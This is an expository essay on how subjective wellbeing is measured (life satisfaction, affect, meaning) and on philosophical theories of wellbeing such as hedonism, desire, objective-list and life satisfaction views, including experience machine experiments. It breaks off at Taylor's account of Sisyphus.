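# Subjective Wellbeing as a Guide to Living: Happiness Measures, Meaning and Purpose

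## What wellbeing surveys ask, and three questions about using the answers

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own rating of how their life feels and how it is going. Psychologists, economists and government statisticians collect these ratings in surveys, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and use them to compare countries, study events such as unemployment or divorce, and judge policies. A person could also use their own rating to decide how to live, by choosing whichever option they expect to raise it most.

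*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, a survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, compared people's choices with their expectations of happiness. One example was a choice between two jobs that differ only in hours and pay. The first pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about seven and a half hours of sleep on a work night. The second pays $140,000, but its odd hours allow only about six. Over 250 work nights a year, the better-paid job means 375 fewer hours of sleep and an extra $60,000 before tax, or $160 for each hour lost. That figure does not settle much, because few people know what an hour of sleep is worth to them.

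A happiness scale seems to offer a way to choose between the jobs. The person imagines an ordinary month in each job, guesses what number they would give if a surveyor then asked about their life (their predicted wellbeing), and takes the job with the higher number. If they expect a 7 from the job with more sleep and a 6 from the job with more money, they turn down the $60,000. They could try to improve the guess by looking up how people who already sleep six hours or earn $140,000 answer the same question.

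The attraction is that pay and sleep can be compared on one scale. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, a chapter in a university textbook, argues that choosing coherently between options that are better in some ways and worse in others requires a single objective, and that the most obvious candidate is how people feel about their lives. The chapter is mainly about public policy, but it recommends the same goal to individuals, as long as they count everyone's wellbeing and not only their own. Someone who followed this advice would also have to consider how the odd hours would affect a partner or children.

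For this to work, the person first has to know which wellbeing measure they are predicting, because surveys collect several, which can give different results.

### Life satisfaction, affect and sense of meaning

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues statistical guidelines to its members, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia (*Measuring subjective well-being*, 2025). Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, usually given as a rating of life satisfaction. Affect is a person's experience of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Eudaimonia is Aristotle's word for living well, and the OECD uses it for people's sense that what they do is worthwhile, along with feelings of competence, autonomy and growth. The part that matters most here is the sense of meaning, which is a person's own report that life is worthwhile,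 makes sense or has purpose.

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends measuring life satisfaction with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The guidance for interviewers explains that the question is meant to capture a judgement, not the respondent's current mood. A survey with room for only one wellbeing question should use this one.

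Cantril's ladder is another way to measure the same component. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on. The polling company Gallup uses the ladder in nearly every country, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the results. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* treats ladder scores as life satisfaction because the two correlate very highly, although the ladder question doesn't mention satisfaction.

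Psychologists often prefer several statements to a single question. *The Satisfaction With Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) introduced a five-item scale that covers overall satisfaction and deliberately leaves out positive feeling and loneliness. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35, and the scoring sheet *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) marks 20 as neutral. One statement reads "In most ways my life is close to my ideal," and another reads "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." The second is harder to agree with because a person can be content today and still regret much of how they got there. A new job could raise a person's rating of the first statement within months but would do little for the second.

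Affect scales use lists of words. The best known is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, which Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) presented in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*. It has ten positive words, such as "interested", "excited" and "proud", and ten negative ones, such as "distressed", "guilty" and "jittery". Respondents rate how strongly they have felt each on a five-point scale, over a period the researcher chooses, from "right now" to "in general". The positive and negative totals were nearly independent. Their correlation was between −.12 and −.23, depending on the period, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. A person can therefore score high on both or low on both.

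Much of that apparent independence comes from the choice of words rather than from emotional life itself. In *New Well-Being Measures*, Diener, Wirtz and colleagues (2010) objected that the PANAS words all describe states of high arousal, so the scale doesn't count feeling contented, grateful or loving, and that "active" and "strong" need not be feelings. Their own list includes broad terms such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant", and respondents report how often they felt each over the past four weeks. On this list, the positive and negative totals correlated at −.60 among nearly 700 students.

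Official surveys keep affect questions short and tie them to a particular day. In the OECD's extended set, people rate from 0 to 10 how much of yesterday they felt happy, calm, worried, sad, tired or stressed. Analysts can subtract the average of the negative items from the average of the positive ones to get a balance between −10 and +10. The shorter core set has one affect question, about pain over the past seven days. The OECD also warns against using the "yesterday" questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large sample evens this out. People scoring their own lives would need to collect answers over many days before the average meant much.

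The OECD measures the sense of meaning by asking respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The respondent decides what counts as worthwhile. OECD reviewers found that fewer countries measure the sense of meaning than life satisfaction. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) covers all the components with four questions, which ask people how satisfied they are with life nowadays, whether the things they do are worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday.

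*The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Steger, Frazier and colleagues, 2006) goes into more detail, with five statements about having meaning, such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", and five about looking for it, such as "I am searching for meaning in my life." Steger and colleagues deliberately left "meaning" undefined so that people could apply their own standards. They also wanted to fix a fault in older scales, which included statements like "I feel really good about my life" and so counted mood and satisfaction as meaning. One of those scales had correlated with life satisfaction at .71. In a sample of 151 students, the new scale for having meaning correlated with it at .46, which means the two shared about a fifth of their variation. People who find their lives meaningful tend to be more satisfied with them, but the two answers are far from interchangeable.

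Respondents rate themselves on Carol Ryff's scales, but Ryff chose the standard. In *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?* (1989), she drew on theories of mental health and adult development to name six features of a person who functions well: self-acceptance, good relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, purpose in life and personal growth. One statement in an 18-item version, as given by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, is "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them." The purpose items measure part of the sense of meaning. The other scales cover more of eudaimonic wellbeing, which concerns developing one's capacities and pursuing worthwhile ends, whereas hedonic wellbeing concerns feeling good. A cheerful person with no goals would lose points for purpose even if they didn't mind having none.

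None of these instruments can show that a life has meaning in the sense that interests philosophers, who treat meaning as a value a life may have whether or not the person feels it. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* gives the example of the Nazis, who felt that what they did was worthwhile. A high score is therefore not proof of virtue, though it can still be a report of how someone's life seems to them.

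The choice of component can change which option looks better. The draft article *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* gives the example of two people. One reports 5 for positive affect, 5 for negative affect and 9 for life satisfaction, while the other reports 8, 2 and 6. The second person feels much better, but the first is much more satisfied. If these were one person's predictions for the two jobs, with the first set of scores belonging to the $140,000 job, that job would be the better choice on life satisfaction, but the job that allows more sleep would be better on affect.

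There is some reason to expect a split in that direction. *The measurement of wellbeing* (Plant, 2019) quotes a summary by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone that says life evaluations keep rising with income even among high earners, while feelings improve with income only up to a threshold. Other researchers have since disputed the threshold. Lost sleep is also directly relevant to affect items such as "tired". A person can therefore follow the rule "take the job that scores higher" only after choosing which score to use, and that choice requires a view about what matters.

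### From Bentham to the statistical office

The idea of adding up happiness is much older than the questionnaires. In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed that public policy should maximise society's total happiness, by which he meant pleasure minus pain. According to a history by the economist Richard Layard, which Plant reproduces, economics developed as the study of this quantity. Economists assumed that they could in principle measure happiness and compare it between people. They also assumed that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's, which gave them an argument for redistributing income unless the loss of efficiency was too great.

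Lionel Robbins attacked these assumptions in 1932. He argued that economists could predict what someone will do by assuming only that the person has stable preferences. In his view, happiness did not have to be measurable or comparable between people, and explaining where preferences come from was not the economist's job. Much of the profession followed him. His approach works for an observer, who can infer that someone who takes the $140,000 job preferred it, but it doesn't help a person who is still deciding and doesn't know which job to prefer.

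Survey researchers outside economics continued to study wellbeing. American pollsters had been asking people about happiness since the 1950s, and in 1961 gerontologists published an index of life satisfaction to find out who was ageing successfully. The sociologist Norman Bradburn's 1969 study introduced the distinction between positive and negative affect. According to Ryff, Bradburn wanted to trace the effects of social change on ordinary people, chose happiness as the outcome partly from common sense, and discovered more or less by accident that the two kinds of feeling were independent. Ryff objects that tools built for such purposes then became the definition of wellbeing, with hardly any theory behind them.

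Economists came back to the subject after 1974, when Richard Easterlin published the finding now known as the Easterlin paradox: richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, yet a rise in average wealth does not seem to raise average satisfaction. The finding is still contested, but Plant credits it with reviving interest. Economics journals still carried fewer than five articles a year on happiness during the 1990s, but they carried more than fifty in 2008. In 2009 a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to collect official data on subjective wellbeing, and the OECD issued its first guidelines in 2013. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member countries measured life satisfaction in national household surveys by 2023.

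Life satisfaction has succeeded as a measure partly because it is convenient. Plant defines happiness as a balance of enjoyment over suffering, which implies measuring affect, but still recommends life satisfaction as a stand-in. The satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds to answer, whereas a full diary of yesterday's feelings takes about 40 minutes, so there is far more data on satisfaction. This reasoning is sensible for a charity that must compare programmes now, but an individual who can keep notes for a few months is not under the same constraint.

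### Value, accuracy and use

Whether to take the job with the higher score depends on three questions, and they call for different kinds of answer.

*Is subjective wellbeing what makes a life go well?* Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, and only some of their theories equate this with subjective wellbeing. The survey literature is also divided. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of a good life beside income, health, safety and social connections, while *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* treats those other things as good because of how they affect people's feelings. Both sides use nearly the same questionnaires, so more survey data will not resolve the disagreement. Plant illustrates the point with two oddly shaped jars. Which jar holds more water is a matter of fact, even if one has to guess, but it is a value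 judgement that the jar with the most water is the best.

*Do the reports track what they are meant to measure?* This question is whether a person who writes down 7 is actually more satisfied, or feels better, than when they wrote down 6. Researchers distinguish reliability, getting the same result in the same circumstances, from validity, measuring the intended thing. Plant's example is using bathroom scales to find someone's height. The scales are reliable because they give the same figure every morning, but they are not a valid measure of height because they measure weight.

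*Does using survey answers to make decisions work?* Someone choosing between two jobs can't yet report how happy they would be in either. They can only forecast it, perhaps with the help of average ratings from strangers, and try to pick the job that would lead to a higher rating. The forecast may be wrong, and the strangers may be unlike them. Aiming for happiness may also change how happy they become.

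A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and two co-authors, whom Plant quotes, point out that making something easier to measure gives nobody a new reason to rely on it. In another choice from the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, a painter can work in a style that brings $40,000 a year and fame only after death, or in one that brings $60,000 a year and leaves no mark. Even a perfect lifetime record of the painter's feelings and satisfaction would include, at most, the pleasure of expecting the fame. Someone who thinks the fame itself made the life go better can accept that the record is accurate and still deny that it covers everything that counts.

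Suppose instead that pleasant feeling is the only thing that makes a life good. People could still report it inaccurately. After a year of sleeping six hours a night, a person may answer 7 because their colleagues look worse, or because complaining about a well-paid job seems ungrateful.

Even with the right theory and accurate reports, the method can lead to a bad choice, because people who accurately report how they feel now may still mispredict how they will feel later. Suppose the person predicts a 7 for the job with more sleep and a 6 for the other, but would in fact have reported a 6 and a 7. Both reports would have been true, yet the prediction would have led the person to choose the job they would have rated lower.

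The independence also works in the method's favour. Someone who values health and friendship for their own sake, and not for the feelings they bring, might still find a falling satisfaction score a good early sign of trouble with either. The scores also don't have to be exact. To choose between two jobs, a person only needs to give the better one a higher score, and someone who always rounds up by a point will usually do that because the same error is in both scores. But the person has to use the scale in the same way in both jobs, and moving to an office full of richer colleagues might change what they mean by a 7.

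## Philosophical arguments about whether happiness or satisfaction makes a life good

Choosing a job because it has a higher predicted wellbeing score assumes that the score measures something worth having more of, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Most of them start from Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Some add the life satisfaction theory as a fourth. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, adopts the philosopher Roger Crisp's idea that any such theory must say both what wellbeing consists in and why that is good for the person who has it. For instance, two people might agree that wellbeing consists in enjoyable experience, while one thinks enjoyment is good because of how it feels and the other because it fulfils human nature.

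### Four theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The best support for this view comes from pain. A person with a migraine can tell that it is bad for them without considering their aims in life, and it would be bad even if they had none. Plant makes a similar argument against the life satisfaction theory, that it seems odd to think suffering harms people only by lowering their opinion of their lives. Hedonism also applies to babies and animals, which can suffer but can't report how satisfied they are with their lives.

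If hedonism is correct, the relevant survey answers are those about affect. A complete measure would cover every moment of a life and weight each feeling by its intensity and duration, so a question about how happy someone felt yesterday samples only a small part of what matters. Life satisfaction could still serve as a stand-in for affect, but feeling satisfied with one's life is only one pleasant feeling among many, and a hedonist has no reason to give it special weight.

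According to the life satisfaction theory, whose best-known defender is the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a life goes well for someone to the extent that they judge it to be going well, by whatever standards they hold. Plant, who rejects the theory, illustrates its appeal with a painter who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but who firmly believes that giving up art for accountancy would make their life worse. If the painter would be happier as an accountant, a hedonist has to say that the change would be better for them, whatever they think. Many people find this hard to accept, because wellbeing means what is good for the painter, not what is good in general. On the life satisfaction theory, the standard survey question about satisfaction measures wellbeing almost directly, and affect matters only as far as the respondent cares about it.

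According to desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. In the usual version, this depends on whether they actually get it, not on whether they believe they have. The painter in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues who could become famous after death would be better off for it if they wanted that fame, even though they would never know. Desire theories explain why different things are good for different people and why someone might sensibly give up pleasure for a goal. They also have a practical appeal for economists, who often assume that they can infer people's preferences from their choices, as *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) points out.

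Satisfying a desire does not always seem to make a life better. Parfit imagined someone who injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies it for life. The drug is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you get one. Thousands of your strong desires would be satisfied, yet it is hard to believe that you would be better off. One response is to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Few people want a life of addiction, so on this view satisfying the cravings would not make their lives better. Parfit also worried about desires for things that never affect one's life again. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train who is being treated for cancer, and you want them to recover. They die, but you never hear of them again. A desire theorist may have to conclude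 that the death made your life go worse.

Survey answers don't directly measure whether people's desires are satisfied. Respondents can report whether they think they have what they want, but they may be wrong, and some of their desires may concern things they will never learn about. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, argues that wellbeing surveys are poor evidence of how far people's preferences are satisfied, and stresses that people can have preferences about things outside anyone's mind.

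Plant thinks the life satisfaction theory is a global desire theory. If all someone wants from life is to run a marathon and fall in love, their overall satisfaction presumably reflects how far they have managed both. The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes the two theories on the grounds that satisfaction involves thinking you are getting what you want, whereas a satisfied desire involves actually getting it. Plant replies that philosophers have proposed versions of each theory based on what people think they have and versions based on what they actually have. The distinction still matters to anyone using a questionnaire, because questionnaires can only record what people think they have.

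Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and love, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Pleasure is often on the list too. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, traces interest in these theories to problems with hedonism and desire theories, including the implausible idea that what is good for people depends entirely on their attitudes. John Rawls's example of a person whose main desire is to count blades of grass illustrates this problem. The person may be content and get everything they want, yet they seem to be missing something, and list theorists can explain what it is.

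The usual complaint is that a list does not show why its items belong on it. Nobody would accept "hattism", Plant's joke theory that wellbeing consists in the number of hats a person owns, but explaining why friendship belongs on the list and hats don't takes some work. It is also unclear how much friendship would make up for a given loss of knowledge. Surveys can cover some of the usual items. Affect questions cover pleasure, and Ryff's scales cover relationships and personal growth, though a person can report warm friendships and be mistaken about their friends.

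The question about whether one's activities are worthwhile doesn't clearly fit any of the four theories. A hedonist would count the sense of meaning only if it felt good, and a list theorist would ask whether the activities really were worthwhile. Some philosophers treat meaning as a value separate from wellbeing.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick published the most famous objection to hedonism in 1974. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, you can connect for life to a machine that gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would forget having connected, so the knowledge that it was all artificial would not spoil anything. Friendly aliens provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick expected people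 to refuse. One way to set out the argument is this:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the better balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience is always better for the person living it.
2. For someone with an ordinary life, life in the machine would have a much better balance.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for that person.
4. Most reasonable people, thinking only of their own good, would still refuse to connect.
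5. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and not just for the pleasure it brings.
6. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people in this way is that it really is good for them.
7. So contact with reality is good for people apart from any pleasure it brings, and hedonism is false.

The argument relies on finding the best explanation because a strict deduction would fail. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. An inference to the best explanation is weaker when there are good rival explanations, and later philosophers have largely looked for better ones.

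Nozick's experience machine objection applies to the life satisfaction theory as well as to hedonism. The machine could make someone judge that their life was superb as easily as it could give them pleasure, so if wellbeing consists simply in being satisfied, advocates of the theory also have to recommend connecting to the machine. Plant often meets advocates who think the theory escapes the objection.

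Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tested Nozick's 1974 thought experiment on 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Many of the reasons they gave had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected some feature of the story, for example by worrying that a machine described as perfect might break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had tried to rule out. In a later study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople failed to imagine the case as described. These results weaken the claim that people refuse while thinking only of their own good.

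People might also refuse because they prefer to keep the life they already have, whatever it is like. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested for it by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in an experience machine, and then asked whether they wanted to leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 24 students answered each version. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 chose it. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose it. In another version, which said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

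The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the prison result without mentioning the prison. That result is weak evidence about how much people value reality, since a person could value it highly and still prefer a comfortable illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because those students could have had both reality and riches, and half of them declined. De Brigard still defends this reply in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But the groups were tiny, and Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing every relationship one had. Reluctance to leave for that reason need not be a bias.

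De Brigard's cases also replace a bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine. To avoid both biases, Weijers wrote a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and respondents say which would be best for him, leaving aside family, friends and society. Of 77 students, 54.5% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who had chosen it in Nozick's original case.

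Weijers later broke this rise of roughly 40 percentage points into parts. Removing irrelevant features from Nozick's story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. The last change, which targets status quo bias most directly, accounts for less than a third of the rise, though choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the bias. Weijers concludes in the 2013 paper that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories, such as hedonism, on which only mental states matter.

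*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) explains why a majority in favor of the machine is compatible with rejecting hedonism. Boris would enjoy the machine far more than reality, so someone could recommend it to him while believing that reality is good for him, but not good enough to outweigh so much pleasure. That belief would also explain why De Brigard's students rejected a real life in prison much more often than one in Monaco. Hedonism requires the stronger claim that reality has no weight of its own.

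To test whether people give reality any weight, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online respondents (90%) said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. But respondents had no option to say that the two lives were equally good. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss a deeper difficulty with such comparisons. If choosing reality involves no loss of happiness, even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it, because of the 1% chance that reality matters. Rowland's best defence is the respondents' written explanations. Most said that reality matters in itself, and only one said that Boris might as well flip a coin. I would not rely on the 90% figure beyond what these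 explanations support, but hedonists can't dismiss it as status quo bias.

Part of what people want from reality may be their relationships. Weijers gave 140 Americans online a cleaned-up version of Nozick's case, and 42% thought it best for themselves to accept the machine. In another group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. Weijers takes this to show that reality loses much of its value without the people in it. A hedonist can instead explain the increase by the loneliness of staying behind.

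Even if every experiment had supported Nozick, hedonists could accept that people want contact with reality for its own sake and deny that it is good for them. A parent may want their children to flourish long after the parent dies, but it isn't obvious that the parent benefits if they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to explain the preference away. Hewitt argued in 2009 that people cannot see where their unreflective judgements come from, so these judgements are not direct evidence of what is valuable. Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. This argument depends on the claim that only pleasure moves people, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that so many refuse the machine.

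This reply also weakens the case for hedonism. If wanting something for its own sake is poor evidence that it is good for us, then the fact that people want pleasure is poor evidence too. Hedonists then have to rest their case on how pleasure and pain feel, which may be enough to show that pain is bad but not that nothing else is. Even with the dispute unsettled, the machine is a useful test for people who plan their lives by affect scores. If they would refuse it while fully believing that it works, they want something besides good affect, whether or not that counts as part of wellbeing.

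### Objections to the life satisfaction theory

Life satisfaction theorists have to defend the overall judgement people make of their lives. Haybron, whom Plant quotes, doubts that most people have a settled view of what matters to them and how to add it up. Someone rating a year in the $140,000 job would have to combine tiredness, savings, pride and missed dinners into one number. Their values may not determine how much each should count, so a 6 and an 8 could reflect what they care about equally well.

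Plant thinks the theory survives this because, if people are the authorities on how their lives are going, they can add things up however they like. That defense is little help to somebody trying to use the theory. If a person could just as easily give sleep a lot of weight or a little when answering the survey, there may be no fact yet about which job would get the higher rating.

Haybron also observes that being satisfied with something means finding it good enough. A person can believe their life is going badly and still be satisfied with it because it could be worse. Plant answers that the theory's defenders don't need the word "satisfied" and can talk instead about judging how well one's life is going. If they do, Cantril's ladder, which mentions the best and worst possible lives, may suit them better than the OECD's satisfaction question.

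Plant's own main objection is "automaximisation". If people really are the authorities on how well their lives are going, then anyone who wants their life to go as well as possible need only decide that it already does. They could give any reason, such as having a philosophy degree or Paris being the capital of France, because a theorist who ruled out silly reasons would be taking back the authority that made the theory attractive. Plant considers this result absurd, but claims to have made the decision anyway, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true.

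If automaximisation worked, governments could stop trying to raise incomes and improve health, and simply encourage everyone to think their lives perfect. The choice between the two jobs wouldn't matter either, since both would be equally good once the person had decided to give them a 10. To locate the mistake, Plant adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it's going well? Most people will prefer the second answer, which implies that the judgement is evidence of whatever makes the life good, rather than what makes it good.

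The natural reply is that people cannot choose such judgements at will. Someone who is in debt and has just lost a friend can write 10 on a form, but they can't make themselves believe that their life could not be better, any more than they can decide to believe that it is raining. Plant holds that we choose our global desires by reflecting on which of our wants we endorse. But people can reach a conclusion by reflection without choosing it, as jurors should when they consider the evidence and reach a verdict.

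This seems to be a good reply to the version of automaximisation in which one decision is enough. Plant would say that a theory has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too, and the reply also runs into trouble in realistic ones. A gay man from a strict religious family may be unable to shake off the belief that his relationship is wrong, although he wishes he could. If his involuntary judgement determines how well his life is going, it is going badly, and it is no longer clear in what sense he is the authority on it. The reply also doesn't rule out a weaker form of automaximisation, in which people change their standards over months or years through practice, company or resignation. On a simple life satisfaction theory, lowering one's standards is as good as improving one's life.

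Plant also objects that the life satisfaction theory leaves out those who make no judgements about their lives as a whole. It implies that nothing can be bad for a dog in agony or for a baby, since neither makes such judgements. A parent couldn't use the theory to work out how the odd hours of the better-paid job would affect a one-year-old, although the child could plainly be better or worse off.

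### Adaptive preferences and rising aspirations

People can lower their standards without deciding to. Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. When a person stops wanting something because they can't have it, philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The fox doesn't notice its preference changing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which he thought a free person could do.

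Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by pleasure or satisfied desire. He argued that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic, so their deprivation barely shows in either measure. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme gave them something to compare it with.

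Sen and Nussbaum conclude that what people are able to do and be matters directly, which puts them close to objective list theories. Their examples don't challenge every theory equally. If the women still felt hungry and ill, a careful record of their feelings might have shown what a satisfaction question missed. Outsiders also risk explaining away answers they don't believe. They need some way to tell whether a person who loses the use of their legs and later reports being as satisfied as before has given up on something valuable or discovered that it mattered less than they thought.

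Sumner responds by keeping the person's authority but attaching conditions to it. In his account of authentic happiness, satisfaction counts towards wellbeing only if the person is informed and autonomous. Plant reports Sumner's example of someone living in contented ignorance with an unfaithful partner. If the truth would leave them deeply dissatisfied, their life is not going well now, however highly they rate it. The requirement to be informed also excludes the satisfaction of people in the experience machine, who are satisfied only because they believe things that are false. Autonomy requires that the person's approval be their own, not the product of manipulation. The women in Nussbaum's example might meet neither condition if they did not know how clean water would benefit their health and had grown up learning to expect little.

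The conditions fix the cases they were designed for but make the theory more complicated. A survey cannot distinguish an informed 8 from an uninformed one. When satisfaction turns out not to be authentic, Sumner can say that the rating lacks authority, but it is harder to say how well the life is going. Upbringing also shapes everyone's standards, and there is no sharp line between upbringing and manipulation. Plant adds that the conditions do not prevent automaximisation, because a well-informed, unmanipulated person could still choose a silly reason for thinking their life perfect. To rule that out, the theory needs the reply that judgements are not voluntary.

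Satisfaction may also fall while a life improves, because aspirations can rise. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, Berggren (2026) builds a mathematical model of this from two older ideas. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that people raise their expectations when their circumstances improve, so the sense of improvement fades. The economist Frank Knight thought that part of welfare lies in learning to want better and more demanding things. In Berggren's model, people can invest in broadening their outlook and deepening their standards, which is valuable in itself but also leads them to judge their lives by a higher standard.

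A much simplified model shows how going to university can lower a person's satisfaction but raise their wellbeing. Let satisfaction be *x* − *a*, where *x* is what a person has and *a* is what they aspire to. Let wellbeing be (*x* − *a*) + *wd*, where *d* is how far they have developed their capacities and *w* is how much that development counts. Suppose someone has *x* = 5, *a* = 4 and *d* = 0 before university, so satisfaction and wellbeing are both 1. Afterwards they have *x* = 7, *a* = 8 and *d* = 5, so satisfaction has dropped to −1. If *w* is 0.5, wellbeing has risen to 1.5, but if *w* is 0, it has also dropped to −1.

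With these numbers, wellbeing therefore rises only if the weight on development, *w*, is above 0.4. Berggren assumes that development has some positive value, so the model doesn't give a hedonist a reason to think personal development is good in itself. For people who already think so, it implies that schools and meritocratic norms could make lives better while appearing harmful in happiness data. Berggren recommends that governments also track how expectations are changing and collect indicators of meaning and personal growth. Similarly, a serious violin student who grows less satisfied with their playing as their ear improves would have reason to track their expectations and growth as well as their satisfaction.

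### What each theory lets a person do with a score

Haybron, quoted by Plant, observes that theories of wellbeing tend to agree broadly about which lives are better and worse. A life satisfaction score that stays at 3 for a year is a bad sign under any of them, because people with such scores are often in pain, short of things they want, or cut off from others. The theories lead to different advice when a score changes for a reason that is irrelevant under one of them, such as a false belief or a change of standards, or when two scores conflict.

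Suppose the person choosing between the jobs expects to feel better in the one with more sleep and to be more satisfied with life in the one with more money. A hedonist should take the extra sleep, because wellbeing consists of feelings and a satisfaction rating is only evidence about them, of little use once there is better evidence. On the simple life satisfaction theory, the person should take the money, because their favourable judgement of their life is itself what makes it go well. Sumner would first ask whether they know what five years of short nights are like, and whether the idea that a high salary means success is really their own.

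A desire theorist treats happiness and satisfaction scores as evidence of whether people are getting what they want, rather than as the goal. If someone wants to be a good parent, a high satisfaction rating suggests they think they are succeeding, but how the child is doing is also evidence. An objective list theorist can count pleasant feelings as one good among several and still hold that a person who has lost touch with their friends is worse off in that respect, even if their satisfaction rating hasn't changed. How much worse off is a matter of judgement, because the list has no formula for combining friendship and pleasure.

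## Philosophical arguments about meaning in life

Surveys let people decide whether what they do is worthwhile, but most philosophers who write about meaning think people can get this wrong. These philosophers distinguish the meaning of life, which is about whether the human race or the universe has a purpose, from meaning in life, which is about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports that most analytic philosophers now study meaning in life, and that they share the assumptions that meaning is good for its own sake, that lives can have more or less of it, and that it is different from happiness or morality.

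Metz (2009) argues in *Happiness and Meaningfulness* that meaning in life is different from happiness, by which he means pleasant experience. If "happy" and "meaningful" meant the same thing, "an unhappy but meaningful life" would be a contradiction, but the phrase makes sense. For example, people who look after an elderly parent may give up activities they would enjoy more, and some artists have produced great work while depressed. A life can also be happy without having much meaning, as when drugs keep someone cheerful but passive.

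Meaning differs from morality too, because making a scientific discovery or becoming a superb dancer can add meaning to a life without making anyone a better person. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, describes staying up all night to sew the wings on a daughter's butterfly costume. Wolf did it out of love, without expecting to benefit or having a duty to make the costume. Wolf thinks people act for similar reasons when they practise the cello or struggle to get a philosophy paper right. Justifying these actions as self-interest or duty would misdescribe why people do them.

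Two imaginary people help to distinguish the main accounts of meaning. One is a collector who spends decades winding an enormous ball of string and loves doing it. The other is a despairing benefactor who runs a charity that saves thousands of lives, but finds the work dull and feels no pride in it.

### Taylor's Sisyphus

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, takes this as a picture of a meaningless life and changes one detail at a time to find out what makes it meaningless. He argues that the task is pointless because it produces no result, not because it takes effort. It would be just as pointless if the stone were a pebble, but it would have a point if each stone stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple.

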